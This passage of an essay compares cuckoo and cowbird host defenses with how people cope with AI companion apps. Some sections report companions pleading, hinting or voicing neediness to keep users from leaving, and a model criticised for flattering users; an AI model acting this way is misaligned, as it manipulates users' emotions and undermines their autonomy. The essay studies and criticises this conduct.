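This is negative whenever r is below 1. For example, suppose a host has four later broods, cuckoos parasitize 20 percent of nests, and rejecting a cuckoo chick saves half a brood. Correct learning gains an average of 0.8 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.32 broods, and misimprinting loses an average of 0.2 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.64. A host that learns therefore raises 0.32 fewer broods on average than a host that feeds every chick.

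Rejecting eggs benefits hosts once parasitism is common enough, but learning to recognize chicks doesn't benefit them at any rate of parasitism. When cuckoos are more common, hosts that learned to recognize their own chicks have more cuckoos to reject, but more hosts have mistakenly learned to recognize the cuckoo chick as their own. These two effects cancel out, so whether learning benefits hosts depends only on r.

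Lotem and colleagues' fieldwork gives a rough upper limit for r. When they removed clutches during incubation, they found new nests for 51 of 62 females. These nests produced about 1.7 young on average, against about 1.8 from undisturbed first nests. Females that lost a clutch and started again therefore produced nearly 80 percent as many young as undisturbed females, after counting those with no new nest found. A host that deserts a chick has less of the season left than one that loses its eggs, so its r should be lower.

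The same calculation gives a different result for eggs. A host whose first clutch contained a cuckoo's egg learns to accept both types. It gains nothing when it is parasitized again, but it doesn't reject its own eggs, so the loss disappears and only the gain from correct learning remains. Hosts whose chicks share the nest with the parasite's chick also see both types together. The model therefore predicts that chick rejection is most common among those hosts, as it seemed to be in 1993.

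### Objections to the model

The derivation depends on hosts having to learn what their chicks look like, because a cuckoo in the first nest can't mislead a host born with that knowledge. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that in many species first-year breeders reject eggs about as well as older birds do, which suggests they don't depend on learning from their own first nest. Biologists had tested whether experience affects responses to chicks in only a few hosts, and those hosts didn't fit the model either.

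Grim offers a different explanation, the "rarer enemy" effect. If cuckoos parasitize 20 percent of nests and the hosts throw out 90 percent of the cuckoos' eggs, only 2 percent of nests will contain a cuckoo chick. The better a species is at rejecting eggs, the less it gains from also rejecting chicks, so chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that fail to reject the parasite's eggs.

Grim's explanation fits gerygones well. They accept cuckoo eggs, perhaps because the eggs are dark and hard to see inside a domed nest, but they throw out the chicks. It fits reed warblers less well. They accept most cuckoo eggs, so egg rejection hasn't made cuckoo chicks rare for them, yet they will feed any chick that researchers put in their nests. Lotem's model explains the warblers better.

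Hosts may also reject more chicks than biologists used to think. As Grim points out, researchers seldom watched parasitized nests until the chick left, and a host that gradually feeds the chick less is much harder to notice than one that carries off an egg.

### Hosts that reject chicks

*Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* studied fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia. Cuckoos hatched in 15 nests, and the gerygone parents threw out all 15 chicks within 24 hours. They never threw out a chick of their own or a cuckoo's egg. An earlier study found that another gerygone population often made mistakes.

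A gerygone that acts this early can save its current brood as well as its time, which moves r closer to 1. In the earlier gerygone studies, the cuckoo hatched shortly after the hosts' own chicks, so the parents saw their own young first. Both facts weaken the argument against learning.

The superb fairy-wren responds later, by abandoning the nest after the cuckoo has emptied it. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reports that fairy-wrens abandoned 40 percent of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo and every nest with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo, but never one of their own broods. The Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specializes in fairy-wrens, and its chick begs much like a fairy-wren chick, while the shining bronze-cuckoo lays in their nests only occasionally.

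A female fairy-wren that rejects a cuckoo chick stops feeding it and starts a new nest. She is more likely to leave if the chick is alone or if its begging call is odd. A University of Cambridge group reports that females get better at spotting cuckoos as they raise more of their own young. Relying on a cue such as the number of chicks partly avoids Lotem's problem, because the female doesn't have to learn what the chick looks like.

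By the time the female abandons the cuckoo chick, she has lost her whole brood and fed the cuckoo for days. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* argues that fairy-wrens rely on this defense because the cuckoos usually get past the ones that involve smaller losses.

Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues proposed in 2012 that female fairy-wrens also teach their young a password by calling to their eggs. The embryos learn a note from the call and later use it when they beg. The female starts calling about ten days after laying, which gives her own embryos about five days to learn the note, while a cuckoo, which hatches earlier, has about two, according to SciTechDaily. When the researchers swapped about 22 eggs between nests, the chicks used their foster mother's note, so they must have learned it rather than inherited it.

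Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues (2013) report in *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* that parents use the note when deciding whether to feed or abandon a brood. If so, the female can avoid misimprinting. She doesn't have to infer what her chicks should sound like from the contents of her nest, because she chose the sound herself.

The password can't be very reliable, though. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* reports that the password study's site had very few cuckoos, and that fairy-wrens elsewhere still raised most of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos they hatched.

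### Deserting a chick without recognizing it

Some reed warblers also desert cuckoo chicks, even though they accept any chick a researcher gives them. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, tested three possible reasons at Czech fish ponds. The parents might be exhausted, responding to having only one chick, or responding to having fed for too long.

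To separate the effect of how long parents feed a brood from the effect of how much food it needs, Grim swapped warbler broods of different ages. Parents whose chicks were nearly ready to leave the nest received chicks about five days younger, so they had to keep feeding for longer than usual. Parents with younger chicks received older ones that would soon leave. Some nests held four chicks and others only one, so the amount of food needed also varied widely.

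Whether parents deserted a brood depended on how long they had been feeding it. They deserted 6 of the 27 broods that needed extra days of feeding and none of the 78 others. Exhaustion should have made desertion much more common in broods of four than among single chicks, but the rates were similar (3 of 13 and 3 of 14). Parents also deserted no single chicks that needed only the usual care, so a chick being alone wasn't the reason either.

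Reed warbler chicks normally leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, and successful nests where care was not extended always finished within 13. A cuckoo chick needs 17 to 21 days. At the same ponds, the warblers deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks (about 16 percent), typically when the chick was about two weeks old. Deserting at that age spares the pair up to another month of feeding.

Grim calls this "discrimination without recognition." The warbler doesn't need to learn what a cuckoo looks like, so it can't learn this incorrectly. The time limit also doesn't harm its own chicks, because they never need the extra days. Cuckoos probably can't evolve a way around the limit, because they already grow as fast as their foster parents can feed them.

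But only six pairs deserted, and Grim stopped at six to spare further chicks. Most parents kept feeding past the usual time. The sudden change to younger-looking chicks probably doesn't explain the desertions, because parents usually deserted three to six days after the swap, and an equally sudden change to older-looking chicks caused no desertions.

### Users who know the companion is an AI

Most people who use a companion app recognize it as software but still respond to it as they would to a person. In the experiment on farewell messages, De Freitas and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI companion, but its pleas and hints still kept them in the conversation.

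*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a tension in users, who know that a chatbot is programmed but still tend to attribute intentions to it. Knowing this can be painful. One person interviewed for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said, while confiding in an AI, that they felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else.

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) examined Character.AI users' posts about the identities they and their chatbots take on. Emotional attachment was the most common emotional outcome, appearing in about a fifth of all the posts. People who post about a companion are probably more involved than the average user, so the share among all users may be much lower. Some users grieved when a chatbot disappeared, and others were hurt by the thought that it was artificial. Some users also grieve when an update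 changes a companion's personality (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*), even though such an update is a clear sign that the companion is a product.

Psychologists still disagree about whether these bonds count as attachment in the strict sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but that the evidence doesn't show true attachment or a distinct addiction. For choosing a defense, it matters more that the bond persists even when people know they are dealing with a machine.

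Most of what draws people to an AI companion, such as its constant availability and apparent sympathy, doesn't depend on their believing it is human.

### Reminders that the companion is an AI

The Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026) reports that some US states, including New York and California, want companies to remind users that a chatbot isn't a person. A reminder informs users who, like a deceived host, don't recognize what they're dealing with, but a typical Replika user already knew this when they installed the app.

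Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, made this argument in a February 2026 opinion paper. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius warns against assuming that mandatory reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. The reminders might also do harm, because someone who talks to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel lonelier when told that nobody is there.

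They expect the risk to depend on the conversation. A reminder during a chat about recipes is unlikely to upset anyone, but it could hurt a user who has just described the death of a loved one. They worry most that a user may come to want to join the chatbot in its own reality. UW-Milwaukee quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that this wish appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. The message is evidence that such a wish can occur, but not that a reminder causes it.

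Evidence that people stay attached to an AI despite knowing what it is directly supports the argument that reminding them won't help. The argument that reminders do harm is plausible but weaker, and needs a trial. The researchers want studies of the best wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence, according to MSUToday (2026).

Reminders might still work if they made a companion seem less human for a while. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial of Replika, suggests this could matter. People who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their human relationships more. But the researchers didn't control how human the chatbot seemed, so people who were already more easily influenced may have given higher ratings on both questions.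 A reminder that weakened the chatbot's influence would also weaken the good effects along with the bad.

The reminder is more promising for people whose beliefs about the chatbot have begun to change. A user who starts out knowing that it is software may, weeks later, believe it is a conscious being in danger. The reminder would then contradict what the user now believes, though it might not persuade them.

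### What people learn from a companion

Misimprinting may have a human counterpart. Someone whose early experience of closeness comes from an AI companion might judge people by that standard and find them disappointing.

Some evidence suggests that adults carry expectations from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's views of their own AI companion strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship. This result can't show whether they learned those views from the companion, because people who tend to see minds in machines would rate both chatbots highly anyway.

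*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) avoids part of that problem by randomly assigning people to talk to an AI or a person. In two studies, with conversations of about 12 exchanges, it found that support from an AI changed people's preferences about whom to confide in even when they hadn't chosen the AI. The AI wrote about 57 words per turn, compared with 15 from the human listeners, so some of the effect may come from longer replies. A preference stated after one conversation is also weak evidence of a lasting standard.

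Young children are the obvious group to worry about. Dana Suskind, a surgeon and professor of pediatrics at the University of Chicago, discusses AI toys in Michigan Public's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'*. She relies partly on psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis that children's brains are primed to learn through social interaction. For instance, babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen.

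Unlike a television, a talking bear can answer a child, and Suskind thinks this could open the gate to learning. The bear would then be a better teacher than television, but also a stronger influence. A bear that always responds patiently might leave a child less prepared for a playmate who loses patience. Suskind compares the bear to fruit snacks, which can make real fruit taste less sweet.

This is an expert's judgment about a new kind of toy, extrapolated from research on how children learn from people and screens. That research gives good reason to be careful with toddlers, but it can't establish that a child who loves a talking bear will later have trouble loving people.

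Imprinting in birds is also a poor model for a child's attachments. In a short period around hatching, a duckling learns the features of whatever it is exposed to, usually its mother, and then follows it. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) notes that exposure alone is enough, although inborn preferences also play a part. A human baby takes months to become attached, usually to several people, and learns from how they treat it.

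Children can also form new attachments after a very bad start. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned young children in Romanian orphanages to foster families or to continued institutional care. By three and a half, the fostered children were much more likely than those who stayed to be securely attached to their caregivers, especially if they had moved before they were two.

Lotem's model still supports a narrower point, that learning goes wrong when the cuckoo is the only chick the host sees but works when the host's own eggs lie beside the cuckoo's. By analogy, a child with a talking bear and attentive parents has plenty to compare the bear with. A child who spends most of the day with the bear because no adult has time is more of a concern. So is a teenager whose first romance is with a chatbot. Most young people who use AI companions also have a close friend, which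 should help, although a friendship may not teach them much about romance.

### Limits that need no recognition

A time limit like the reed warbler's could protect people who already know they are talking to an AI. A user who stops after half an hour doesn't have to decide whether the companion is manipulative. The limit also works against appeals that people recognize and don't mind, such as a companion hinting that it has one more thing to tell them. It wouldn't affect what happens during the half hour.

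*Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a randomized experiment on related limits with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who could set their own daily limits on social media and other apps reduced their use by about 16 percent. The researchers paid another group to cut back for a few weeks, and that group continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped.

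In the closest trial with AI, Zhao and colleagues studied a two-week break. Its effect on loneliness outlasted the break, which suggests that a break can change habits. But the break was complete and enforced, and most participants used AI for practical tasks, so the result isn't evidence for a daily limit on a companion app.

A prompt that suggests a break is weaker than either, because the user can dismiss it. OpenAI added such prompts to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. On a companion app, a prompt could also backfire, because if it leads the user to say goodbye, the companion can reply with a plea or a hint. A prompt would work better if it let the user close the conversation without another message from the companion.

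The harder problem is where to set the limit. The warblers' rule works because their own chicks need at most 13 days and a cuckoo needs at least 17. Nobody has found a similar gap between helpful and harmful use of a companion. Students used Flourish so briefly that almost any limit would allow it. But on another companion app, conversations that mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, so a 20-minute limit would interrupt many of the people who were getting relief.

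A limit that users choose avoids some of this, because they know more about how they spend their evenings than a company or a government does. But it is easy to evade, since someone who reaches the limit in one app can open another. A parent can set the limit for a young child, and the case for a strict one is stronger because the child loses less by missing a conversation with a toy.

Limits can also apply to what a companion asks for. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that a companion never express neediness, jealousy or distress when a user leaves, and never imply that it has needs the user must meet. This advice is for designers, but users can adopt a version of it by deciding in advance to say goodbye once and close the app, whatever the reply. Most of the people who wrote back to Jessie repeated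 that they were leaving, and with this rule they could have left after their first goodbye.

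## What it costs to refuse or to leave

A host that correctly identifies a parasite's egg still has to get rid of it, and the attempt can do more harm than the parasite would. The host may break its own eggs, run out of time to nest again, or lose the whole clutch when the parasite comes back. People who give up an AI companion face a different kind of loss, because many of them miss it.

### Broken eggs

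Hosts with bills too small to grasp a foreign egg have to puncture it. Cowbird eggs have thick shells that are hard to puncture, and the attempt may damage the eggs beside them.

Birds that reject a parasite's egg usually do little damage to their own. *Video Recording Reveals the Method of Ejection of Brown-Headed Cowbird Eggs* (Rasmussen and Sealy 2009) describes 12 ejections by American robins and 17 by gray catbirds. None of the birds harmed its own eggs, although the catbirds punctured three of the cowbird eggs. Baltimore orioles lose more, an average of 0.43 of their own eggs for each cowbird egg they puncture, close to the half an egg that reed warblers crack. Moskát and colleagues, studying great reed warblers, saw a bird lose one of its own eggs along with the foreign one at only one nest.

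Losing half an egg matters little to a reed warbler, which will raise none of its own young if it keeps the cuckoo. Such a loss matters more to hosts that can raise some of their own chicks beside the parasite. Dickcissels, small North American grassland birds, lose an average of 1.1 eggs or nestlings when they accept a cowbird's egg, 2.0 when they eject it, and 1.8 when they try to eject it and fail. Even a dickcissel that knows which egg is the cowbird's therefore does better to keep it, and 64 percent either accept the egg or stop trying to eject it.

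Some hosts also give up on ejecting eggs that are awkward to move. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, gave blackbirds unusually heavy model eggs. The birds recognized them as foreign but ejected only 21 percent. *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition and rejection* reports that Oriental reed warblers pecked at model eggs in 85 percent of filmed nests but got rid of 70 percent, though the difference could just about be due to chance. The warblers ejected large models less often than medium ones and deserted them more often. Few real parasites lay eggs as heavy or hard as the models, so these experiments probably exaggerate how often physical difficulty stops a host from ejecting an egg.

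### Deserting the nest

A host that can't eject a parasite's egg can still abandon the nest and build another. Davies points out that a host does poorly by deserting if nest sites are scarce or food is running out, and also if some of its own young would have survived beside the parasite. Suppose a host can raise 40 percent of a normal brood alongside a cowbird. It should desert in May if a new nest would yield 80 percent, but stay in July if a new nest would yield 20 percent.

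The 80 percent figure is realistic for a nest lost early enough, since great reed warblers recovered nearly that much after Lotem and colleagues removed their clutches. The 20 percent figure is invented. A pair that deserts too late to nest again recovers nothing that year.

Desertion also becomes less common as the clutch fills. *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts* followed gray bushchats in China for five seasons. The birds deserted 14 of 16 nests when a cuckoo laid among one or two eggs, but 8 of 50 when it laid among four or five. A cuckoo chick would destroy the eggs in either case, so staying didn't save them. But a female that leaves after one egg can probably lay the rest elsewhere, while one that leaves after five has to produce a whole new clutch.

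### Parasites that punish refusal

In 1979 the behavioral ecologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that some cuckoos make hosts cooperate by destroying the nests of those that throw out cuckoo eggs. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. Stephen Rothstein, who reviewed Zahavi's paper, told Kuznik (1997), in *Bullies of the Bird World*, that he had thought the hypothesis was unlikely to find support but was clear and testable.

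Manuel Soler and colleagues tested whether great spotted cuckoos retaliate against hosts that reject their eggs, using magpies in southern Spain from 1990 to 1992. They removed the cuckoo's egg from 29 parasitized nests and left it in 28 others. Predators then completely destroyed 16 of the 29 nests (55 percent) but only 3 of the 28 (11 percent). Three more of the nests without their cuckoo egg were partly destroyed, apparently by cuckoos. According to Kuznik, researchers looked for the same behavior in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan but did not find it.

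A wrecked nest doesn't show which animal wrecked it, so Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, controlled which animals could reach the nests. They studied prothonotary warblers in Illinois, which nest in holes and readily use nest boxes. Mounting the boxes on greased poles kept out nearly all predators other than cowbirds, and a smaller entrance hole kept out cowbirds too. The warblers don't reject cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed them.

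| Treatment of the nest | Nests | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds free to return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird egg, cowbirds free to enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds free to return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds shut out throughout | 16 | 0% |

Nobody watched cowbirds destroy these nests, but it's hard to think of another culprit. Nests stayed safe after the egg was removed if cowbirds couldn't get back in, so removing the egg did no harm by itself. Cowbirds also left alone 17 unparasitized nests that warblers started after the cowbirds had stopped laying for the year.

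The 20 percent in the second row is evidence of another behavior, called farming. A cowbird that finds a clutch too far along to parasitize can destroy it, and the warblers then start a new clutch that she can lay in. Farming may also explain some of the attacks on nests that had lost their cowbird egg, since those nests look unparasitized. The 36 percentage points above that 20 percent are therefore the better estimate of retaliation.

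Both behaviors seem to benefit the cowbirds. The researchers found the new nests of 20 females that had lost a clutch in this way, and cowbirds had laid in 85 percent of them, compared with 36 percent of other nests at the time. Warblers raised 60 percent fewer young per nest when the researchers removed the cowbird egg than when they left it. That figure covers one nest per pair, not a whole season, but the warblers are unlikely to have caught up because so many second nests were parasitized.

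### How common retaliation is

Nest boxes are conspicuous and stay in the same place, so cowbirds may find them easier to check than nests hidden in bushes. Evidence for retaliation is thinner elsewhere. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) uses records of dark-eyed juncos at a field station in Virginia. Researchers there had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46, and the nests with the cowbird eggs removed did better.

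That comparison is weaker than it looks. Cowbird chicks can ruin a junco brood on their own, so removing the egg could help even if some cowbirds retaliated. The comparison with 1,539 nests that cowbirds had never parasitized is a better test. If retaliation were common, those nests should have done clearly better than the 116, but they did not. Some doubt remains because the researchers removed eggs when the occasion arose, not at random.

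Turner and colleagues also found that juncos had little reason to accept a cowbird egg, since only 5 of the 46 nests that kept one produced any young juncos. Retaliation can make a host accept only if accepting lets it raise some of its own young, as it does for the warblers in Illinois. Davies makes the same point about the common cuckoo. A reed warbler that keeps the cuckoo loses its whole brood anyway, so the threat of losing it gives the warbler no reason to accept.

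Even great spotted cuckoos don't retaliate at every stage. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced newly hatched cuckoos in magpie nests with magpie chicks and saw no sign of retaliation. Retaliation probably keeps a few hosts from evolving rejection, but it can't explain why so many accept parasites.

### Why hosts might give in

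*Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) models a population that contains both retaliators and farmers. When a host rejects a retaliator's egg, the retaliator destroys the host's clutch and lays again, and she repeats this until the host accepts. A farmer destroys a clutch before she lays, lays in the replacement clutch and never returns. A third kind of parasite neither retaliates nor farms.

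A host that always rejects raises nothing once a retaliator has found it. The real choice is between accepting at once and rejecting first but giving in after retaliation. Rejecting a farmer's egg spares the host the cost of raising the chick. Rejecting a retaliator's egg gains nothing, because the host loses a clutch and then raises the chick anyway. From the model's equations, accepting at once is better when

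m > (n − e) / (n + s),

where m is the share of parasitized nests in which the parasite is a retaliator, n is the cost of raising the parasite's chick, e the cost of ejecting its egg and s the cost of nesting again. If the chick costs the host two young, a new nest costs one and ejection is free, the host should accept at once when retaliators account for more than two-thirds of the foreign eggs.

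The parasites' success depends in turn on how many hosts accept an egg at once. Suppose a farmer lays four eggs in a season and a retaliator, who spends time checking nests, lays three. If half the hosts accept at once, the farmer gets two chicks from her four eggs. The retaliator needs one egg for a host that accepts at once and two for a host that has to learn, an average of 1.5, so her three eggs also produce two chicks. Retaliators do better than farmers if fewer than half the hosts accept at once, and farmers do better if more than half do, because hosts that already comply don't need to be threatened.

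The host and parasite populations therefore cycle. Retaliators spread while hosts resist, until hosts do best to accept at once. Retaliators then lose their advantage to farmers, whose eggs are worth rejecting, so resistance pays off again. The swings grow larger over time. Hosts accept a good deal of parasitism during these cycles, but only because of the retaliators. Farming alone gives a host no reason to accept, since the farmer destroys the clutch before the host has had anything to reject.

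The result depends on retaliators returning to the same host. In an earlier model, they were no more likely to return than other parasites, and hosts did best by always rejecting parasitic eggs. Many of the Illinois warblers' second nests had a cowbird egg, which supports Abou Chakra and colleagues on this point, although the researchers don't know whether the same females laid them.

### Living with the parasite

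Hosts that would lose more by rejecting cuckoo eggs than by accepting them may still be able to reduce the damage. In *The Evolution of Clutch Size in Hosts of Avian Brood Parasites*, Medina, Langmore and colleagues (2017) found a mistake in the argument, often made by biologists, that hosts should lay smaller clutches so that each cuckoo destroys fewer eggs. A bird that raises four broods of five and a bird that raises five broods of four both produce 20 young. If a cuckoo takes one brood from each, the bird with smaller clutches is left with 16 young and the other with 15. But more broods give cuckoos more chances. If they take a quarter of all broods, both birds are left with 15 on average.

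Researchers who modeled clutch size predicted that hosts should lay clutches at least as large as those of other birds. They then compared 828 species from Australia, America and southern Africa. Hosts did not have smaller clutches than other species, and the hosts that lose most by raising a parasite had larger ones. A larger clutch can't save chicks from a cuckoo that empties the nest, but it produces more young in the nests that cuckoos miss. A comparison between species can't establish that parasitism caused the difference. Individual magpies, at least, don't seem to adjust to the risk. When researchers played sounds that signaled a high risk of parasitism, the birds didn't change their clutches or reject more eggs.

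A long breeding season also reduces the harm from parasitism. Davies describes the splendid fairy-wren of Australia, which may have five months to breed and a territory that can support only a limited number of young. A pair that loses its first brood to a cuckoo can often catch up by the end of the season. It remains unclear why the pair doesn't reject the cuckoo's egg and save itself the work of raising the chick.

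People can tolerate an AI companion in a similar way, by keeping it but turning off its notifications, refusing its paid extras and not letting it cut into their evenings with friends. This suits someone who would lose a lot by leaving, but it doesn't change the product. Just as a cuckoo raised by a tolerant host goes on to parasitize other nests, a careful user's subscription still helps fund the product.

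### Missing a companion

The pain of giving up an AI companion differs from the retaliation of a cowbird, which destroys a clutch it would have left alone if the host had complied. Someone who gives up a companion loses a source of comfort, and would miss it as they would miss a friend, even if the company had been entirely honest and had made leaving easy. The pain therefore isn't evidence that the companion was manipulative.

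A companion that pleads or role-plays grabbing the user's arm at a goodbye comes closer to retaliation, but it has nothing like a host's clutch to destroy, and the pressure ends when the user closes the app. A company could do more by deleting a user's history as soon as a subscription lapses. Whether it did this as a threat or to save on storage, the user would lose the same messages.

The best evidence on how much people miss an AI companion comes from changes that companies made without asking users. De Freitas and three colleagues published a study in 2026 of Reddit posts written after Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023 and after OpenAI moved to GPT-5 in 2025. After both changes, people who had written about the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than other users to show signs of poor mental health in their posts and to long for the old version.

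Replika users expected that losing their companion would disappoint them about as much as losing a favorite app, car or game character, but that they would mourn the companion more. This is a good reason to think the distress is grief rather than a customer's annoyance that a product has got worse.

This evidence doesn't measure how much it hurts to leave by choice. People who post on Reddit after an update are probably among the most upset, and people are often wrong about how long they will grieve. A sudden loss may also hurt more than a planned one, although users who choose to leave may feel guilty. Leaving must hurt many people only slightly. After a month with a warm chatbot, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were only a few points sadder than others when a conversation ended.

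The grief can be strong enough to change what a company does. Replika restored erotic roleplay for existing users within two months of removing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer, from ChatGPT. Users campaigned under the slogan "keep4o," and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

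These campaigns gave users some protection against a company changing their companion on a whim. They also make it harder to fix a harmful companion. Critics thought GPT-4o flattered people too much, for example, but the users most attached to a feature will fight hardest to keep it.

### Relationships with no natural end

A cuckoo chick becomes independent about five weeks after hatching, whatever its foster parents do. Many human relationships also end or loosen without anyone deciding it, as people graduate, move away, change jobs or get tired of each other. An AI companion doesn't move away or lose interest, so the relationship lasts until the user leaves or the company changes or closes the product.

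The longer a user's relationship with a companion lasts, the more they have to replace if they leave. A companion's character comes partly from the underlying model and partly from what it has stored about the user, including old jokes, the names of relatives and the story of a divorce. Someone who switches to another app has to share all of this again. The bushchats had a similar reason to stay with a nearly complete clutch. For some users the old messages also serve as a diary, and losing them would hurt even if they no longer wanted the companion.

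Character.AI's users learned in 2026 how little control they have over how the service ends. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Its sellable assets included users' chats, and TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December for just over $32 million, but a court must still approve the sale.

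According to the company's announcement of the auction, the service will continue and adult users' data will go to the buyer. Adults will keep their companions, but a new company will hold what they confided. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not be transferred, which keeps their confidences out of the sale along with everything they might have wanted to keep. None of these users chose this outcome or did anything for which a parasite could be punishing them.

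### Making it easier to leave

Tapering is the obvious way to soften a loss, and Character.AI has tried it. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s within a month. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and lowered the limit as the date approached. No trial seems to have compared a gradual exit from an AI companion with a sudden one.

Tapering isn't always better than quitting at once. When Nicola Lindson-Hawley and colleagues at Oxford randomly assigned 697 smokers to quit abruptly or cut down over two weeks, 49 percent of the abrupt group were still not smoking four weeks after their quit day, compared with 39 percent of the gradual group. This result may not carry over to AI companions, but tapering has an extra drawback if the companion responds to every goodbye with pleas to stay, because a user who tapers has to say goodbye more often.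 Tapering makes most sense for people who rely on a companion when they are in despair, since it gives them time to find a person or service to turn to instead.

Users who export their messages can leave the app and still keep them as a diary. Exporting can also help someone move to a less manipulative app, though the companion may not seem the same there, because the export contains the message history but not the model that wrote the replies. Exporting therefore helps people switch apps more than it helps them quit. It may even tempt someone who wants to quit, since the file could bring the companion back in an afternoon.

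Deletion protects the user from a later sale, provided the company really deletes the data and the user acts before the sale goes through. It's also permanent, so it should come after the export. Someone leaving a personal agent also needs to cut off its access to their email and shopping accounts.

Notice before a closure or major update gives users time to do these things and to say goodbye if they want to. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University surveyed 58 users of a companion app called Soulmate when it shut down in 2023. Some were indifferent, others mourned, and some rebuilt their companion on another service. Notice can't prevent the grief, but it costs little for a company that is still solvent. De Freitas wants designers to avoid abrupt updates, because a companion that changes without warning can make its users anxious and lead them to seek even more reassurance from it.

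Other relationships probably make leaving easier than any of these measures do, just as a bird loses less by deserting its nest when it has time to nest again. Those relationships need to be in place beforehand, which is hard on people who took up an AI companion because they had nobody else. If De Freitas is right that companions draw on the wish to care for someone, a widower who gives one up could miss being needed as much as being listened to. A weekly phone call from his son would give him someone to talk to but wouldn't make him feel needed. Looking after a grandchild or a neighbor's dog might help more.

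## Whether defenses can keep pace

Hosts that accept parasites may be showing evolutionary lag, or they may have reached an equilibrium in which rejecting parasites would harm them more than accepting them. A lagging host should get better at rejecting parasites over generations, whereas a host at equilibrium should change only if parasites become more common or rejection becomes less harmful.

The same question arises about people. If users put up with manipulative AI companions only because the companions are new, they may learn to resist them, as long as the companions don't change faster than users can adapt.

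### Hosts that met cowbirds recently

Brown-headed cowbirds spread across North America over the last two centuries as farmers cleared the forests. Birds of grassland and scrub had already lived with cowbirds for a long time, but many forest birds met them only when clearing left their nests close to open fields. Davies thinks comparing these old and new hosts gives perhaps the most convincing evidence that defenses lag behind parasitism. Hosoi and Rothstein found that the old hosts reject parasitism more often, even after allowing for how many of its own young each species loses to a cowbird. Rejection increases with these losses among the old hosts but is unrelated to them among the new hosts, as we would expect if the new hosts had not had time to adapt.

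The dunnock, a small European bird, is harder to explain. It lays plain blue eggs but accepts the cuckoo's speckled brown one, even though cuckoos in Britain parasitize it about as often as they do hosts that reject their eggs. Cuckoos have also parasitized dunnocks since at least the late fourteenth century, when Chaucer accused the cuckoo of murdering the dunnock that raised it.

Whether six centuries is long enough for rejection to spread depends on the model. Davies and Brooke assumed a constant rate of parasitism and calculated that rejection would need several thousand years. Takasu (1999), in *The role of theoretical models*, let the number of cuckoos rise and fall with their success, and rejection then spread within a few hundred years. On the slower estimate, the dunnock could still accept cuckoo eggs because it has not had time to evolve rejection, but on the faster one its acceptance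 needs another explanation.

### Why acceptance can last

Takasu's model also shows how a population can stay divided between hosts that accept and hosts that reject. It starts with one population of cuckoos, one of hosts, and a gene that makes hosts reject. Rejecting has a drawback, so it benefits hosts overall only when there are more than a certain number of cuckoos, which is the same break-even rule as before.

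If every host accepts, cuckoos multiply past the break-even number, and rejecters begin to spread. Cuckoos can't breed in rejecters' nests, so cuckoo numbers then fall back to the break-even number, where rejecters do no better than accepters and stop spreading. The population reaches the same mixture if it begins with nearly all rejecters, because cuckoos are then so scarce that accepters do better. A larger host population can support more cuckoos, so it ends up with a higher share of rejecters. In a small enough population, rejection never spreads.

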